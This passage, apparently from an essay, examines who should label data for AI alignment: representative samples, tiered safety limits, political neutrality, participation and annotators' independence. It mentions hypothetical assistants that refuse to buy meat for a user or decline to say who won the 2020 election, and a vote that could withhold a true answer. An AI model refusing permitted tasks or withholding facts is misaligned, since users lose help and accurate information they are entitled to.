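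They also deny that every minority position deserves to be preserved, or that belonging to a marginalised group makes someone an expert on it. The relevant insight comes from reflecting with others on shared experience and resisting the causes of unfair treatment. A developer might learn more about the joke from an organisation that deals with religious harassment than from ten randomly chosen believers. But such an organisation may not share the views of ordinary members, so its evidence about harm does not give it a mandate to speak for them.

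### Where representation should stop

A representative sample is a poor source of evidence on questions that most people get wrong. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions of independence and competence, although versions with weaker conditions exist. The theorem can also apply to a panel of only experts, so it does not by itself favour public input.

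Safety rules set another limit. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers for models that adapt to their users. The top tier bans content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or written sexual abuse of children. Companies add their own restrictions and requirements in the middle tier, and users express their preferences in the bottom one. No lower tier can override a higher one. The same structure could apply to annotators, whose votes would then count only within the top tier's limits.

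The proposal does not settle what belongs in each tier, beyond content that is already illegal, and it acknowledges that drawing the limits is a value judgement. Basing the top tier on national law could also block helpful answers to gay users in some countries. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a count of 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex activity.

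Kazeev and Phan worry mainly that a good sample would reproduce people's prejudices. They cite surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia reject homosexuality, and an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They write that representing every group's typical view offers a choice of biases rather than abolishing bias.

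One proposal is that a model should be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, regardless of anyone's preferences. Beyond these requirements, it can adapt its style and take different sides on real trade-offs, such as between individual freedom and duty to family. To the objection that the requirements are themselves a Western product, the proposal's proponents reply that developers can check each one against something other than opinion, such as reality, outcomes or the model's own estimates of what is true.

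That reply works better for accuracy than for prejudice. A model could say that same-sex couples should not adopt without stating a checkable falsehood, contradicting its own estimates or breaking a law. By Kazeev and Phan's own figures, physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so only evidence of its harm could exclude it. The floor also doesn't decide whether the joke about fasting is acceptable. Ruling out prejudice requires a moral principle, such as equal rights, and a developer who relies on one should say so.

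### Politics, power and pay

Because a moral principle is needed, someone could object that "inclusion" is a neutral name for one political outlook. The choice of groups to balance is not neutral. Most of the projects described earlier balanced their pools by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by party or religion. Steingrüber and Baum add that even a fair vote rests on assumptions, such as that everyone should count equally, which some of the people affected might reasonably reject. Another vote could not justify those assumptions, because it would rely on them too.

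Defenders of inclusive annotation can answer that no alternative is neutral either. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that every alignment method contains a political philosophy, because a model has to follow something, whether average opinion, expert judgement or fundamental rights. Small, unrepresentative pools of annotators also have political leanings. In their paper on personalisation, Kirk and colleagues cite early research in which more training on human feedback made a model more liberal than conservative and more polarised on gun rights and immigration.

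This answer shows that inclusive pools are at least as neutral as narrow ones, though they may still not be neutral. A developer can test its motives by asking whether it would keep the labels if a representative pool turned out more conservative than expected. If it would discard them, it is applying its own values or a fixed limit, and should defend that choice openly instead of attributing the result to the public.

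Another objection is that representative sampling is only consultation if the people sampled have no power over the outcome. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein ranked public participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control. She put informing and consulting people in the middle and classed both as tokenism. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that traditional AI practice gets no higher than these rungs. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) adds that participants usually comment on small design matters while others set the agenda, including whether to build the system at all.

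Coyne largely concedes the point by requiring the developer to consent to the annotators' authority. OpenAI kept the final decision in its public exercise on its Model Spec, so by Coyne's standard the exercise produced evidence about preferences but gave participants no authority. To give them authority, the company would have to promise in advance to follow their decision on a defined set of questions and face consequences for breaking that promise. *The urban right to AI* (2026) suggests rights to audit a system and conditions that would force a pause.

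Not every use of a model needs this much public control. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. The designers have not coerced anyone if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop, but they may have if everybody has to shop through that assistant. The case for public authority is therefore stronger when one model dominates or when several share the same values. But a choice of chatbots does not help people affected by a model they do not use, such as those whose posts it moderates.

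Paying annotators raises a further doubt about their authority. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference labels come from paid annotators inside managed production systems, which hardly resemble a legislature. Coyne replies that an organisation can delegate authority to people it appoints, as a government does when it creates an independent agency to supervise it. Payment doesn't rule out independence either, since judges draw a salary from the state and can still rule against it.

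Annotators are comparable to judges only if they have similar protections. Judges keep their posts after unwelcome rulings, whereas a developer can usually drop an annotator whose labels it dislikes. An outside body could select the annotators and guarantee their pay regardless of how they label, while the developer checks their work only for inattention. Without such safeguards, a company could screen out dissent and then blame "the public" for the result, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

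### A different account for each part of the task

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing an account for each. Factual accuracy requires evidence from people with relevant knowledge, and offensiveness requires evidence about community standards. Style can follow the designers' preferences, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. A representative group should have the authority to decide politically controversial questions. Separate labels cost more, but Coyne cites research in which they worked better than a single overall judgement.

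Harmlessness is a hard case because it does not belong to any one of these dimensions. Suppose a user with diabetes asks how to fast during Ramadan. Answer A tells the user not to fast, while Answer B explains how to reduce the risks and recommends seeing a doctor first. Doctors can judge the medical advice, and Muslim annotators can judge whether each answer understands the fast. Neither group's knowledge settles how much risk a chatbot should help an adult take. Reasonable people disagree about that, so by Coyne's criteria either the designers or a representative group could decide.

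How the groups are weighted determines which answer wins. If the doctors rate A one point higher and the Muslim annotators rate B two points higher, equal weights favour B, but giving the doctors three times the weight favours A. Coyne anticipates this problem and replies that the weights should be chosen using one of the three accounts. That makes the choice visible, but someone still has to pick the account, and at present the developer does.

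One of Coyne's own examples, whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, is also difficult. Coyne assigns this question to authority, even though the answer is a fact, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A developer could split the task again, using evidence to decide what the model says and a public vote to decide whether it answers. But the public could then vote to withhold a true answer. Even Kazeev and Phan's floor would not prevent this, because they treat refusal as satisfying all the floor's constraints.
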